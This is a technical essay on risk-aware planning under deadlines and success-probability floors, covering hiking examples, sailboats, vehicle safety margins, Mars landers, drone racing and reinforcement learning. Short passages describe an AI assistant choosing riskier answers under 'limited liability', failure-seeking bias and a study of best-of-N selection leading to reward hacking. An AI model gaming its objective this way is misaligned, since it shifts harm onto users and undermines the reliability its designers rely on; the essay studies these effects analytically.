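A hiker at the foot of the mountain should take the ridge with 20 or more steps left and the canyon with 8 to 19. With 19 steps left, the ridge would get the hiker to the hut one step late, which under this objective is as bad as dying. The hiker would therefore take the canyon even if it succeeded only once in a hundred trips and every failure were fatal. A hiker who instead minimized expected time plus a 200-step penalty for failure would take the ridge and arrive one step late.

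Hou and colleagues write that an agent can take more risks while it has spent little of its budget and should avoid them as the limit approaches. The two-leg trip shows both this pattern and its opposite. With 6 hours left, the shortcut does no harm even if it turns out to be slow. With 3 to 5 hours left, the traveller should avoid it. With 1 or 2 hours left, the safe option is too slow, so the traveller loses nothing by trying the shortcut.

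McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, found late gambling in a simple model of robot soccer, where the threshold applies to the score at the end of the match. In each of 120 steps the team chooses one of three styles of play:

| Style | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% |

Balanced play gives the best expected goal difference at every step. A team that always plays that way wins 44.2% of its matches and loses just as many. A team maximizes wins minus losses by attacking when behind near the end and defending when ahead. It then wins about 50% of its matches and loses 35%, although it gives up a quarter of a goal on average in every step of offensive play.

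For a soccer team this is reasonable, because a 5–0 defeat counts the same as a 1–0 defeat. In other tasks, someone else may bear the extra harm of a heavy loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when a budget runs out, and calls the resulting incentive limited liability. In one example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and has built up 10 points of user satisfaction. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 90% and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 95% and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so its own average gains are 8 and 9, and it gives the extreme answer. A deadline has a similar effect, because an agent that misses it loses nothing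 more by being later or by doing damage along the way.

### Time to spare, and no time left

With fewer than 8 steps left, the hiker can't reach the hut in time by any route. Every action then has value zero, so going home, continuing along the ridge and walking into the canyon are all optimal.

Ample time creates the same problem. A hiker with 30 steps can start along the ridge at once or rest for ten steps first, and both plans are certain to succeed, so the objective gives the hiker no reason to arrive earlier. A planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may waste all ten spare steps, and then a single delay missing from the model makes the hiker late. Using $N^*$ as the deadline removes spare time at the start, but good luck along the way can create it again. On the two-leg trip with a 6-hour deadline, a traveller whose first leg takes 1 hour has 5 hours left for a 3-hour road.

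One remedy is to keep shortening the deadline. At each step, the agent finds the smallest remaining time that gives the same chance of success as the time it really has, and acts as if only that much were left. This doesn't change its chance of meeting the real deadline, and the table already contains the values it needs.

Another remedy is to bring the average back as a second objective. Randour and colleagues do this for a commuter who must never take more than 60 minutes. Cycling satisfies the requirement but always takes 45 minutes. The best plan is to wait for the train, but go home and cycle after three delays in a row, which takes at most 58 minutes and averages about 37. For deadlines that the agent may sometimes miss, Hou and colleagues cite a 2008 proposal by Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel to minimize expected cost while staying within a cost limit with at least a set probability.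 In *Dynamic Stochastic Orienteering Problems for Risk-Aware Applications* (Lau, Yeoh and colleagues, 2012), theme park visitors have a fixed closing time and a required chance of meeting it, and the planner chooses the most rewarding set of attractions that meets this requirement. In all three cases, the deadline is a constraint, and a separate objective determines which of the plans that satisfy it is best.

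### A sailboat with a deadline

Wang, Patnaik and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-aware stochastic control of a sailboat*, compared planning for a deadline with minimizing expected time. A boat can't sail straight into the wind, so it has to zigzag, and it loses speed each time it swings its bow across the wind (a tack switch). In their model, the boat stands still for 2 units of time during each switch. The wind's strength is constant, but its direction wanders randomly.

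The state consists of the distance to the target, the wind direction relative to the target, the side on which the boat is sailing (its tack) and the time left. At every point of a fine grid, the program compares the best steering angle with switching tack immediately and keeps whichever gives the better chance of arriving in time. It starts from zero time left and works upward in steps of 0.025 units. Wang and colleagues then simulated 100,000 trips to estimate the distribution of arrival times under each policy.

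Both gaps in the objective had to be filled by hand. If the boat was certain to arrive in time, the deadline was shortened at the start to the earliest one it was still certain to meet. If the boat could no longer meet the deadline during a trip, it switched to the policy that minimizes expected time.

| Wind | Deadline | Chance of meeting it: minimizing expected time | Chance: planning for the deadline | Mean arrival time: minimizing expected time | Mean: planning for the deadline |
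|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steady drift | 56 | 52.5% | 58.9% | 54.46 | 55.95 |
| Slow drift | 42 | 5.8% | 17.2% | 43.83 | 44.30 |
| Faster drift | 43.5 | 8.8% | 26.6% | 43.93 | 43.97 |

In the first case, the boat starts on the wrong side of the wind. To minimize expected time, it switches immediately and almost always has to switch back later. Two switches make a very early arrival difficult, and more than a third of these trips take longer than 58 units. With a deadline of 56, the boat stays on its original side, because one switch is enough if the wind turns in its favour. Staying is more likely to succeed with a steady drift, because the direction of the wind's turn is predictable. Under the slow drift, the policy for the deadline needed no switches in 99.1% of trips, while the policy that minimizes expected time nearly always needed two.

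In the first case, more boats met the deadline, but the mean arrival time rose by 1.49 units, or 2.7%. The higher mean implies that the policy is less likely to meet some other deadline, because a policy at least as likely to have arrived by every moment could not have a higher mean. Wang and colleagues make the same point from their arrival curves and note that each policy is usually best only for its own deadline. The rule for hopeless trips, which they describe as fairly arbitrary, partly determines how late the unlucky boats arrive. A different rule would change the mean without changing the 58.9%.

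The benefit was also limited to certain starting positions and deadlines. Without drift, it was noticeable for deadlines between about 52 and 57. The two policies did almost equally well from many other positions, and Wang and colleagues prefer the simpler one there. The success probabilities in the table are all below 60%, so a sailor who needs a 95% chance of arriving can't infer much from them about how much this kind of planning would shorten the deadline.

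## Minimum-time control of vehicles and robots

A car or drone can trade reliability for speed by taking a different route, as a hiker can, or gradually on the same route, by braking later or passing closer to a wall. Engineers limit the loss of reliability with safety margins, and the required probability of success determines how wide those margins have to be.

### Why the fastest motion has no reserve

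Suppose a car has to cover 100 metres of straight road, starting and ending at a standstill, and can accelerate or brake at no more than 4 m/s². The fastest plan is to accelerate as hard as possible for 50 metres and brake as hard as possible for the other 50, which takes 10 seconds. Control engineers call this *bang-bang control* because the command jumps from one extreme to the other.

Since the car starts at rest, its speed after $s$ metres is at most $\sqrt{8s}$, and since it has to stop at 100 metres, its speed is also at most $\sqrt{8(100-s)}$. The bang-bang plan always drives at the lower of these limits, so no other plan covers any stretch of the road faster. With a speed limit of 15 m/s, the fastest plan would be to accelerate fully to 15 m/s, hold that speed and then brake fully. In a bend, tyre grip limits the speed, and the fastest line usually touches the edge of the track.

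A plan that uses every limit in full fails if any of them is lower than expected. If the brakes are 5% weaker than planned, the car passes the stopping point at 4.5 m/s. If their strength varies symmetrically around the planned value, half of all runs overshoot. In racing, according to *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates* (2025), the minimum-lap-time trajectories that today's planners compute are often so close to the limits of grip and track that even expert drivers may find them difficult or unsafe to follow.

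Suppose that a car's brake strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of its average. The designer can plan for weaker brakes than the car probably has. The car then starts to brake earlier, and brakes more gently if the brakes turn out to be strong.

| Brake strength assumed in the plan | Probability of stopping in time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of average | 50% | 10.00 s |
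| 88.4% | 99% | 10.32 s |
| 84.5% | 99.9% | 10.45 s |

In this example, raising the probability of success from 50% to 99% takes only 3% more time.

A reserve also leaves the controller some steering to correct errors, which a bang-bang plan does not. The p-Sulu Planner, described in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013), assigns part of the permitted failure probability to the chance that a correction requires more than the motors can deliver.

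### From a collision probability to a margin

Suppose a drone flies past a wall while wind and measurement errors push it sideways. Let the sideways error have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the planned path is $m$ metres from the wall, the drone hits the wall when the error towards it exceeds $m$, which has probability

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

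where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $z$. To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, the planner needs a margin of

$$m\ \ge\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The formula turns a limit on a probability into an ordinary distance. The planner can treat the wall as $m$ metres thicker than it is and then plan as if there were no noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margins are as follows:

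| Permitted collision probability at one moment | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 m |
| 1% | 1.16 m |
| 0.1% | 1.55 m |
| 0.001% | 2.13 m |

Without any margin, the probability of success is 50%. Increasing the margin from 0.64 m to 1.16 m reduces the risk of failure by nine percentage points, while the next 0.38 m reduces it by less than one. If time rises in proportion to the margin, the extra time needed rises steeply as the required probability of success approaches 100%.

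The smallest probabilities in the table depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If one gust in a thousand came from a distribution three times as wide, the collision probability at a margin of 2.13 m would be about 0.009%, nine times the permitted value. At a margin of 0.64 m, the same gusts would make almost no difference.

The margin also depends on how errors accumulate. If the drone never corrects its course and every step adds an independent push of the same size, $\sigma$ grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the margin after 100 steps has to be ten times the margin after one. Feedback prevents this growth. In a test by Ono and colleagues with 100 random obstacle positions, planning with feedback gave a better objective value than planning without it every time, though by only about 1% on average.

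### Dividing the risk along a path

A drone can hit a wall at any point of its flight, so the requirement has to cover the whole path. Engineers call this a joint chance constraint. The exact probability of at least one collision is difficult to calculate because the drone's positions at different moments depend on each other. Most planners instead limit the sum of the collision probabilities at each moment, as with the risk budget for the ten mountains. This is safe because the probability of at least one collision is never greater than that sum, a rule called *Boole's inequality*.

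How the planner divides the risk budget greatly affects speed. For example, a racing car might have the same 0.5 m error and a permitted crash probability of 1%. The planner checks the car's position at 50 moments, but the car is near a wall at only two of them, one at a tight corner and one at a gentle corner. Each metre of margin adds 1 second at the tight corner and 0.2 seconds at the gentle one.

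| Division of the 1% budget | Margin at the tight corner | Margin at the gentle corner | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 50 moments | 1.77 m | 1.77 m | 2.12 s |
| Equal shares for the two corners | 1.29 m | 1.29 m | 1.55 s |
| Best division: 0.86% and 0.14% | 1.19 m | 1.49 m | 1.49 s |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the corners the risk allowance that the straight sections don't use. Giving the tight corner a larger share saves only another 0.06 seconds. In the best division, a small increase in risk saves the same amount of time at either corner, which is also the time saved by lowering the required probability of success by that amount.

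*Iterative risk allocation* finds such a division automatically. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, apply it to a spacecraft that approaches another while staying inside a permitted region. The method works as follows:

1. Start with some division, such as equal shares, and find the best plan for it.
2. Calculate the risk that this plan really takes at each constraint. Where it is less than the share, take back part of the unused risk. The plan remains valid and its cost does not change.
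3. Give this risk to the constraints that use their full shares. The plan can now move closer to those limits, which lowers its cost.
4. Repeat until the cost stops falling.

For one constraint region without obstacles, choosing the shares is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a division that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Obstacles make the problem harder because a vehicle can pass them on either side, and the p-Sulu Planner also has to search through those choices.

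*Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) applies uneven margins to racing cars. It minimises lap time and tightens the limits on tyre grip according to probability, placing margins where they bring the most benefit along the track.

In the 100 random obstacle problems, Ono and colleagues compared their method, which optimizes each constraint's share of the allowed failure probability, with an earlier planner that makes the shares equal. Both had to keep the failure probability below 1%. The earlier planner failed 0.022% of the time. The new method failed 0.96% of the time and used 8% less control effort, so it clearly succeeded at the stated problem. But its vehicle also hit obstacles 44 times as often, and a designer who had chosen the 1% limit without much thought would have been better off with equal shares.

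Boole's inequality can leave some of the risk budget unused even when it is divided in the best way. If a drone that drifts through a wall usually stays on the wrong side for five checks, the sum counts the same collision five times, and the true risk is about a fifth of the calculated one. When the failures are independent, almost none of the budget goes unused. For example, 50 equal shares of a 1% budget give a total risk of 0.995%.

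Checking only at separate moments creates an error in the other direction by underestimating the risk, because a vehicle can cut across the corner of an obstacle between two checks. One path in the p-Sulu tests appears to do this, and *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) warns that its own constraints have the same problem. Checking more often or treating obstacles as slightly larger reduces the problem.

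Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, avoid both errors by working in continuous time. They end a run when the vehicle first leaves the safe region and apply a fixed penalty, so they do not need to add up separate risks. All other penalties stop accumulating at that moment, so the exit penalty has to be high enough to prevent failure-seeking bias. They adjust it by hand until the vehicle is safe enough.

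### The p-Sulu tests

In the best-known test of the p-Sulu Planner, a vehicle must get past several obstacles, go through two waypoints and reach a goal within 15 minutes. The planner minimized control effort (the sum of the vehicle's accelerations, which is roughly proportional to fuel use) rather than time, and it scheduled the arrival right at the 15-minute limit.

For comparison, Ono and colleagues used Sulu, an older planner that ignores noise. Its path ran right along the edges of the obstacles, and the vehicle hit them in 94.1% of ten million simulated runs. This high rate is not surprising, because about half of all errors lead to a collision at each point where a path touches a wall, and with four independent points the chance of at least one collision is already about 94%.

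The p-Sulu Planner planned paths under limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% on the probability of hitting an obstacle. Its safety margins grew as the limit fell, and the vehicle failed in 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095% of runs, or about 95% of the permitted risk each time. The plan for the 0.001% limit also satisfies the other two limits, but the planner's objective did not reward the extra safety.

The paper gives costs for an indoor test, though not for these three plans. In the test, the vehicle can take a narrow passage or a detour around an obstacle. With a limit of 10%, it takes the passage at a cost of 1.21. With a limit of 1%, it takes the detour and the cost triples to 3.64. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the cost only to 3.84, because the vehicle is already on the detour and only has to widen its margins. A designer who set the limit to 1% without comparing these costs would not know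 that a limit ten times stricter raises the cost by only 5%.

Ono and colleagues also planned three air taxi flights around no-fly zones and a Japanese cargo spacecraft's approach to the International Space Station. For the spacecraft, failure means missing one of the planned positions.

| Task | Permitted risk | Risk with p-Sulu | Risk when ignoring noise | Extra cost of p-Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
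| Air taxi, flight 1 | 0.01% | 0.0027% | 37% | 13.6% |
| Air taxi, flight 2 | 0.01% | 0.0026% | 23% | 12.9% |
| Air taxi, flight 3 | 0.01% | 0.0028% | 37% | 11.5% |
| Cargo spacecraft | 0.5% | 0.29% | 100% | 0.3% |

The air taxi used only about a quarter of its permitted risk. One likely reason is that Boole's inequality counts a vehicle more than once if it stays inside a no-fly zone. The extra costs are small for such large reductions in risk, but a planner that ignores noise is a weak baseline.

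The spacecraft test includes a better comparison, a conventional approach along a fixed path through the middle of the safe zone. It failed less than once in a million simulated runs and needed a total change in speed of 8.73 m/s. The p-Sulu Planner needed 7.32 m/s, which saves about 12 kg of fuel on a 16.5-tonne vehicle, but it failed almost three times in a thousand. Its failure rate was more than 2,000 times higher because Ono and colleagues had set the required success probability at 99.5%, a requirement they added to the real docking sequence.

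Spacecraft designers have traditionally set margins by rules of thumb. In *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty*, Oguri and Lantoine (2026) replace these with chance constraints in a plan for a mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. Like a planner with a deadline, they minimize a quantile instead of an average, in this case the amount of propulsion that is sufficient in 99% of cases.

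### A price on crashing: landing on Mars

Mars missions already use a minimum probability of success. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, operators decided whether another course correction was necessary by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold of 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. During the landing, a spacecraft has to make its own decisions because radio signals take too long to arrive. The Curiosity rover's descent took 7 minutes, while a signal needed 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

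Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, developed a planner for such decisions. Their planner calculates the best action for every possible position in advance, and the spacecraft looks up the action for its current position. A lander that the wind has pushed towards a different safe site can therefore land there, whereas the p-Sulu Planner fixes an intended path and a rule for returning to it.

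The calculation uses Boole's inequality and puts a price $\lambda$ on every step in a forbidden area:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\text{cost}+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of steps in a forbidden area})\big].$$

Like the method of Schmid and colleagues, the planner adjusts the penalty for failure until the best policy just meets the required probability of success. Each trial penalty requires a complete backward calculation, and the search usually takes 10 to 30 trials.

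In a path-planning test on 100 random maps, lowering the permitted risk from 1% to 0.1% lengthened the average path from 82.6 to 86.7 units. Lowering it further to 0.01% lengthened the path only to 87.2. These figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off, because path length had a very small weight in the objective, which mostly rewarded ending exactly at the goal. On one of the maps, risk limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% led to measured failure rates of 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%.

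The Mars test uses a 2 by 2 kilometre square of real terrain, which the planner divides into four million cells. The lander can correct its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. Steep slopes and rocks are forbidden. The planner minimizes the distance the rover has to drive after landing to visit a set number of scientific targets.

| Permitted risk | Risk of the chosen policy | Price of a crash | Expected drive |
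|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 725 m | 638 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 801 m | 645 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 910 m | 646 m |

With the risk of a crash limited to 0.1%, the lander took less than a sixth of the permitted risk. When the penalty for a crash rises past 801 metres, the best place to aim switches from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and the risk falls from 0.574% to 0.016%. No penalty gives a risk between these two values, so the planner returned the safer policy.

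Mixing the two policies can use up the rest of the risk budget. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* gives the expected drive as 645.49 m for the safer policy and 641.02 m for the riskier one. Choosing the riskier policy for 15% of landings brings the risk to exactly 0.1% and the average drive to 644.82 m. Compared with always using the safer policy, this optimal plan shortens the average drive by 0.67 m and makes a crash six times as likely.

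The failure penalties in the table explain how such a result can be optimal. At the 1% limit, the planner treats losing a lander as equivalent to driving 725 metres, which is surely far less than any space agency would accept. The penalty depends on the terrain and the limit, not on the lander's value. A designer who saw this penalty could recognize that the limit was too loose.

Even these penalties may overstate how much the planner tries to avoid a crash. The paper's cost map gives every forbidden area the same value, $\lambda$, which suggests that a crashed lander counts as driving zero metres. In that case, the average drive after a successful landing is 645.6 m under the safer policy and 644.7 m under the riskier one. About 3.6 m of the 4.5 m difference between the policies would then come from counting crashed landers as zero, another instance of failure-seeking bias.

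A slower trip can also be more reliable. For example, some slow routes to the Moon let a lander descend more steeply, which shrinks the area where it may come down. A limit on travel time therefore rules out some of the most accurate landings. NASA's two GRAIL spacecraft took such slow routes, which lasted 112 and 113 days.

### Racing

Races illustrate the trade-off between speed and reliability well, because teams push their vehicles to the limit and crashes are common. Most races don't require a minimum probability of success. Instead, the rules and the training method penalize crashes.

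In competitions for small Roboracer cars, a crash adds 5 seconds to the lap time and the car then continues from the middle of the track. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule to evaluate its cars. Under this rule, a more aggressive line that saves 0.1 seconds per lap improves the expected time if it raises the crash probability per lap by less than 2 percentage points. With a 2% chance of crashing on each lap, about 18% of ten-lap races would include a crash. The conventional controllers in the study had settings that prevented collisions on all the training tracks, which may have made their laps slower.

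Many controllers have not reached the best possible trade-off between speed and risk, so they can get faster without becoming riskier. Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC*, cut the lap time of an aggressively tuned drone by 6% while avoiding collisions. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025), a simulated car learned to copy an expert that drove near the limit. Small copying errors in fast, tight turns were enough to send it off the track. Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training made the lap times more consistent without changing their average much.

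More accurate position estimates can also make a drone faster, since a smaller $\sigma$ means a smaller margin. In *On Your Own* (2025), an autonomous drone was 1.27% faster on average than a professional pilot in an arena with tracking equipment. Without that equipment, it was 3.65% slower than the fastest human. Sudden jumps in its position estimate caused crashes until the team filtered them out, which allowed more aggressive settings. The drone flew very consistently alone but handled other drones on the track less well than the human pilots did.

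*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a best lap of 5.10 seconds for its drone and 5.19 seconds for a champion pilot. These times are a poor measure of reliability, because a best lap comes from the luckiest successful run, and a controller that crashed on all its other laps could still set one.

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report both times and a success rate in *MonoRace*. Their drone won the main time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and a knockout tournament against human world champions. It flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds with a single camera and no external tracking. The team trained several neural networks and named each after its fastest real time, from M16 to M23. The faster networks were less robust. The most reliable, M23, took about 23 seconds and completed 88.4% of 43 flights.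 Most of its failures came from development or hardware problems rather than its flying.

With only 43 flights, the true success rate could plausibly be from 75% to 95%. The training method did not require any particular rate. All the networks were trained with the same crash penalty, and their speeds differed because of other parts of the reward and how much the simulated drone varied during training.

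The competition format also affected how much risk was worth taking. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a team whose drone was still usable after a crash lost little more than one attempt. A network that finished half its flights would have a 94% chance of at least one valid time in four attempts. In a knockout race, one crash can mean elimination. The team used M17 in the quarter-final and the faster M16 in the semi-final and final. Neither the drone nor its human opponent finished the final.

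Bahnam and colleagues simulated each network 100 times with large random changes to the drone's physical properties. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. All the networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs, including the fast ones that were less reliable in reality. This happened because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors of the camera-based position estimates. If the team had used these simulations to choose a network before the real flights, and had required a success rate of 85%, every network would have qualified and the fastest would have been the obvious choice.

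## Learned agents and wrong estimates of success

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the planner knows how often each plan succeeds. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate these probabilities, and some of its estimates will be too high. An agent that minimizes time is especially likely to act on these overestimates, because an overrated shortcut can appear to meet the required probability of success when it doesn't.

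### How selection favours overrated plans

Suppose an agent has a slow plan that always succeeds and ten shortcuts that each succeed 93% of the time. With a floor of 95%, it should reject all ten. The agent doesn't know the true figures, so it tries each shortcut about 160 times. Its estimates then have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.93\times0.07/160}\approx0.02$, or two percentage points. A shortcut appears to meet the floor if its estimate is at least one standard error too high, which happens about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one shortcut appears good enough is

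$$1-0.841^{10}\approx82\%.$$

With three shortcuts the probability would be 40%, and with thirty it would be over 99%. The more options the agent has, the more likely it is to fall below the required probability of success.

The shortcuts that pass have an average estimate of about 96%, so the agent estimates that it has a percentage point of slack. If it minimizes unconditional time and can give up without penalty, it uses up this supposed slack as well, and its true success probability falls to about 92%. Underestimates don't make up for this, because an agent that underrates a good shortcut takes a slower plan and loses only time.

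*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with simulated robot arms. At each decision, a trained model proposes several short sequences of movements. A checking program simulates each sequence and scores its safety and its progress towards the goal. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, such as random shifts of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects.

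One of their selection rules resembles minimizing time under a required probability of success. It discards every sequence for which the checker predicts a safety violation, then picks the remaining sequence with the most progress. On the same set of decisions, this rule picked an unsafe sequence 95 times when it had 5 candidates and 161 times when it had 75.

More candidates still helped slightly on average. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, the arm violated a safety constraint in 10.3% of runs with one candidate and 9.1% with 75, under a rule that weighed safety against progress. With an accurate checker, the rate fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit of more candidates. In one group of tasks, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75, but this was a difference of only four runs out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues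 selected the group because it showed the effect strongly.

### A race with unknown dynamics

Anderson, Byl and Hespanha (2025), in *Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control*, studied a minimum-time problem in which the controller has to learn how its vehicle responds. The vehicle moves along a line from position 0 to a target between 1 and 1.05. Everything beyond 1.05 is a crash zone. At each step the controller gives a command $u$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the position changes according to

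$$x_{t+1}=x_t+g(x_t)\,u_t+\text{noise}.$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The factor $g$ is 1 for most of the way but rises to about 4 near position 0.75, and the controller is not given this information in advance. A full command there moves the vehicle by about 0.4, far past a target that is 0.05 wide.

The controller minimizes the expected number of steps while keeping the probability of a crash at or below 25%. A run ends when the vehicle reaches the target or crashes, or after 15 steps. Without the limit on crashes, the controller could lower the expected number of steps by crashing early, which is the failure-seeking bias that Roche and colleagues describe. Anderson and colleagues enforce the limit with a penalty for crashing, as in the chance-constrained dynamic programming used for the Mars lander. They apply the same penalty if the vehicle has not arrived by step 15,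 so the controller can't avoid it by keeping the vehicle still.

The controller learns the dynamics using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Where there is little data, the predicted positions are widely spread, and the calculated crash probability accounts for this.

Anderson and colleagues started with datasets of up to 40 random drives and added one further drive, which they chose in one of four ways:

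- another random drive
- a fixed series of commands, planned to be the fastest under the current model
- the current best controller, which reacts to the vehicle's position
- a series of commands designed to improve the controller's expected performance in the later race.

The paper simulates 1,000 outcomes of the extra drive for each method and counts how many of the resulting controllers met the 25% limit. With small datasets, most did not. Another random drive produced so few acceptable controllers at every dataset size that the paper leaves out their finishing times. The designed drive produced the most acceptable controllers at every size except 10 drives, where the reacting controller did better. With the larger datasets, nearly all the controllers from designed drives met the limit.

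Two problems can explain the failures. Sometimes the model was so uncertain that the controller couldn't guarantee the limit, and it then tended to use all 15 steps. In other cases the controller was too aggressive. In an example with 25 random drives, the other methods led to stronger commands at some positions than a controller with perfect knowledge would give, which raised the risk of a crash. The designed drive had mainly reduced uncertainty about what happens near the target when the command is zero, and its controller's commands did not exceed those of a controller with perfect knowledge.

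Once nearly all the controllers from designed drives met the limit, they also finished significantly sooner than the others. Better data can therefore improve both reliability and speed, whereas an agent that already knows its frontier must trade one for the other. The test was easy, though, with a single dimension and a generous limit. Verifying a crash probability of 1% would probably take much more data.

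### Step penalties

Most agents that learn by trial and error have no explicit minimum probability of success. In reinforcement learning, the designer gives rewards and the agent learns to maximize their expected total. To make the agent hurry, the designer usually subtracts a small penalty for every step or discounts later rewards.

Suppose a success earns $\Delta$ more reward than a failure and every step costs $c$. Apart from a constant, a policy with success probability $q$ and unconditional time $U$ then has the score

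$$\Delta\,q-c\,U.$$

This is equivalent to a failure penalty of $\Delta/c$ steps. Depending on the step penalty, the hiker therefore takes the ridge (100% success), takes the canyon (90%) or stays at home (zero), and no step penalty reliably produces 95%.

A standard example in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows how strongly the step penalty affects behaviour. An agent moves on a grid of four columns and three rows, with a wall in one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 10% of the time each. The textbook mostly uses a step penalty of 0.04. Solving the grid for other penalties gives the following results:

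| Penalty per step | Equivalent failure penalty | Probability of reaching the good exit | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 steps | 100% | 7.7 |
| 0.04 | 50 steps | 98.6% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 steps | 97.3% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 step | 11% | 5.0 |

With a penalty of 0.02, the agent never risks the bad exit. If it slips into the square beside that exit, it pushes against the wall until a sideways slip carries it away. With a penalty of 0.04, it walks straight back up and accepts a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit on each attempt. With a penalty of 2, it heads for the nearest exit even though it is the bad one. A designer who wanted a success probability of 95% would have to find the right penalty by trial and error, and the probability might jump from above 95% to below it.

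Cliff walking, an example from *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, also involves wrong estimates. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start, from which it can still reach the goal. The path along the edge takes 13 steps and the path along the top row takes 17.

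While it learns, the agent explores by choosing a random action 10% of the time. The Q-learning algorithm values each action as if the agent would act perfectly from then on, and it learns the edge path. Another algorithm, Sarsa, accounts for the continuing random actions and learns the longer path. On the edge path, each of 11 steps has a 2.5% chance of being a random move over the cliff, so about 24% of attempts include a fall. Q-learning therefore collects less reward than Sarsa during training, even though its path is four steps shorter.

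If the random actions stop, the edge path never fails and is the better choice. But a real robot may also slip for other reasons. A fall adds about 106 steps, including the lost progress, so the edge path is faster on average than the top row only if the chance of slipping over the edge is below about one in 300 per step. An agent trained without slips would have no reason to leave the edge.

### Discounting

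If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the discount factor is $\gamma$, a success after $T$ steps is worth $\gamma^T$. The agent behaves as if every step had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending the run without reward. Discounting therefore favors speed, but how much reliability the agent gives up for it depends on the length of the trip.

For the ridge and the canyon, the agent compares $\gamma^{20}$ with $0.9\,\gamma^8$, and it takes the ridge if $\gamma$ is above about 0.991. If both routes were twice as long but just as reliable as before, it would take the ridge only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.996. An agent with a discount factor of 0.993 would therefore take the reliable ridge at the original lengths and the risky canyon at the doubled lengths. It would also switch to the canyon at the original lengths if the designer divided each step into two shorter ones without adjusting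 the discount factor.

Discounting can also make an agent underestimate its own reliability. Pan and colleagues train agents with an explicit minimum probability of success, and their method learns an estimate that can never exceed the true probability. If the estimate meets the minimum, the true probability does too. But the estimate shrinks by the discount factor $\gamma$ for every step to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps would get an estimate of only 37%, and a policy that always needs more than five steps could never get an estimate of 95%.

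To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide the number by the average value of $\gamma^T$ in successful runs. This gives a better estimate of the success probability, but no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Without the correction, the agents were too cautious and had higher costs.

### Learning with dead ends and a floor

Dead ends make trial-and-error learning slow as well as risky. Polar, de Barros and colleagues point out in *Dead-End Discovery and Secure Exploration via Large Language Models* that an agent may keep acting in a dead end for a long time without any sign that the run is lost. Learning can then take too many steps to be practical.

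If each step costs 1 and nothing ends the run, the estimated cost of a dead end also keeps rising as the agent learns. De Mari Pereira and de Barros address this with two algorithms. Finite-Penalty Q-learning uses a finite penalty for failure, and Dual Dyna-Q also learns a model of the world. In tests on grid navigation and symbolic planning problems, both reached the goal reliably at a reasonable cost and did much better than standard methods, including discounting.

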